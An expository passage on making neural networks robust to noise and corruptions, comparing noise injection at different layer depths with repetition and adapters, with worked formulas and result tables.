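Here g is the gradient, the direction in which a change to that layer's values raises the training error fastest. k is the number of updates, ε sets their total size, and η makes older noise fade. Training already calculates g to adjust the weights, so each update needs little extra computation.

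Liu and colleagues found that VGG-16 was most robust on CIFAR-10 when they added noise to the first four layers, and less robust when they included deeper layers. When they added noise to only one layer, the benefit was smaller for deeper layers. The method reduced errors on corrupted images to about 76% of an ordinary network's, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 92.1% to 91.7%. Adding Gaussian noise to the input during training raised errors on corrupted images by 17%.

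They conclude that shallow layers are more critical to robustness, and support this with a formula in which early noise passes through more weight matrices. But the formula gives only an upper limit on how much the output changes. In VGG-19, random noise faded with depth, though deliberately harmful noise does not necessarily fade.

A simpler explanation is that every later layer can learn to adapt to noise added in layer 1, while noise added in layer 12 never reaches the first eleven layers. The attacks and corruptions in the tests also altered the input image, so noise in the early layers resembled them most. Early layers could therefore be the best place to add training noise even if they aren't the most fragile.

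Researchers tested this differently in 2026, adding noise at one of five depths in a small convolutional network. They recorded how a corruption changed the activations at that depth, generated noise with the same pattern of correlations, and retrained all the layers after it. Noise at one of the first three depths worked better than noise at the last two. The advantage was clear for deliberate attacks but smaller for ordinary corruptions. The benefit of retraining with noise depended heavily on the type of corruption.

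| Change to the image | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with matching noise |
|---|---|---|
| Partly covered | 46% | 78% |
| Rotated | 28% | 63% |
| Motion blur | 30% | 64% |
| Elastic distortion | 79% | 77% |

Noise modelled on one corruption rarely helped against a different one, so the type of noise mattered as well as its position. Adding noise earlier in the network also meant retraining more layers, which could partly explain why the early positions did better.

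### Removing noise compared with changing weights

The benefit of treating layer i can be written as

benefit = r_i h_i − s_i

Here h_i is the harm that noise in that layer causes, r_i is the share of this harm that the treatment removes, and s_i is the harm the treatment does to the network's ordinary computation. A layer profile gives information only about h_i.

In the simplest case of repetition, ranking layers by h_i also ranks them by benefit. Running a layer n times and averaging the results removes the same share of independent noise variance in every layer, so r_i is equal for all layers. It does no harm to clean computation, because averaging identical results gives the same result, so s_i is zero. This helps explain why guided repetition beat uniform repetition in all six tests by Borras and colleagues. Running a layer on precise digital hardware also removes noise without harming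 clean computation.

For an adapter, both r_i and s_i can differ from layer to layer. Suppose noise in an early layer lowers the score by 10 points, and an adapter there recovers 30% of them but does 5 points of damage elsewhere. The network ends up 2 points worse than it would be without the adapter. If noise in a late layer lowers the score by only 2 points, an adapter that recovers the same share and does 0.1 points of damage leaves the network 0.5 points better.

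The damage is hard to avoid. Suppose a layer with weights W should receive x but receives x + δ, where δ is the error caused by a typo. If M is the change that the adapter makes to the weights, the output is

(W + M)(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ + Mx + Mδ

Suppose an error δ changes a layer's input from x to x + δ. The layer, with weight matrix W, should still output Wx. An adapter that adds a matrix M to W must satisfy Mx = 0 to leave the output on clean inputs unchanged, and Mδ = −Wδ to cancel the error. It can do both only if errors lie in directions in which clean inputs have almost no component. The adapters that Labiosa and colleagues trained could act on only four directions in each weight matrix, and different typos probably cause errors in many more directions.

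Random noise is even harder to cancel because it occurs in every direction, including the signal's. Suppose a single activation has signal and noise that each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The best fixed multiplier is one half, which removes three quarters of the noise variance but also half of the signal. The table compares this multiplier's average squared error with that of running the layer twice.

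| Treatment | Error with noise | Error without noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Halving the value | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Averaging two runs | 0.5 | 0 |

Both treatments halve the error when there is noise, but only the multiplier causes an error when there is none.

Repetition would not have helped with the typos, however, because a digital layer produces the same result each time it is given the same misspelled word. Patching removes the error without changing any weights, but it requires the clean text, and anyone who had that could give it to the model directly.

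You can't tell from a layer's fragility how well retraining will repair it, even when the noise is inside that layer. Wietrzykowski's results for layers 1 and 8 of SmolLM2 illustrate this.

Training with noise also changes the weights, but in tests by Wang and colleagues it raised noise tolerance far more than averaging a few repeated runs could. All the layers could adapt together, and errors on clean activations mattered little because the finished network was meant to run with noise. Those errors start to matter if the noise becomes weaker, as they did for LeNet-5. Averaging repeated runs doesn't have this drawback in a network trained without noise.
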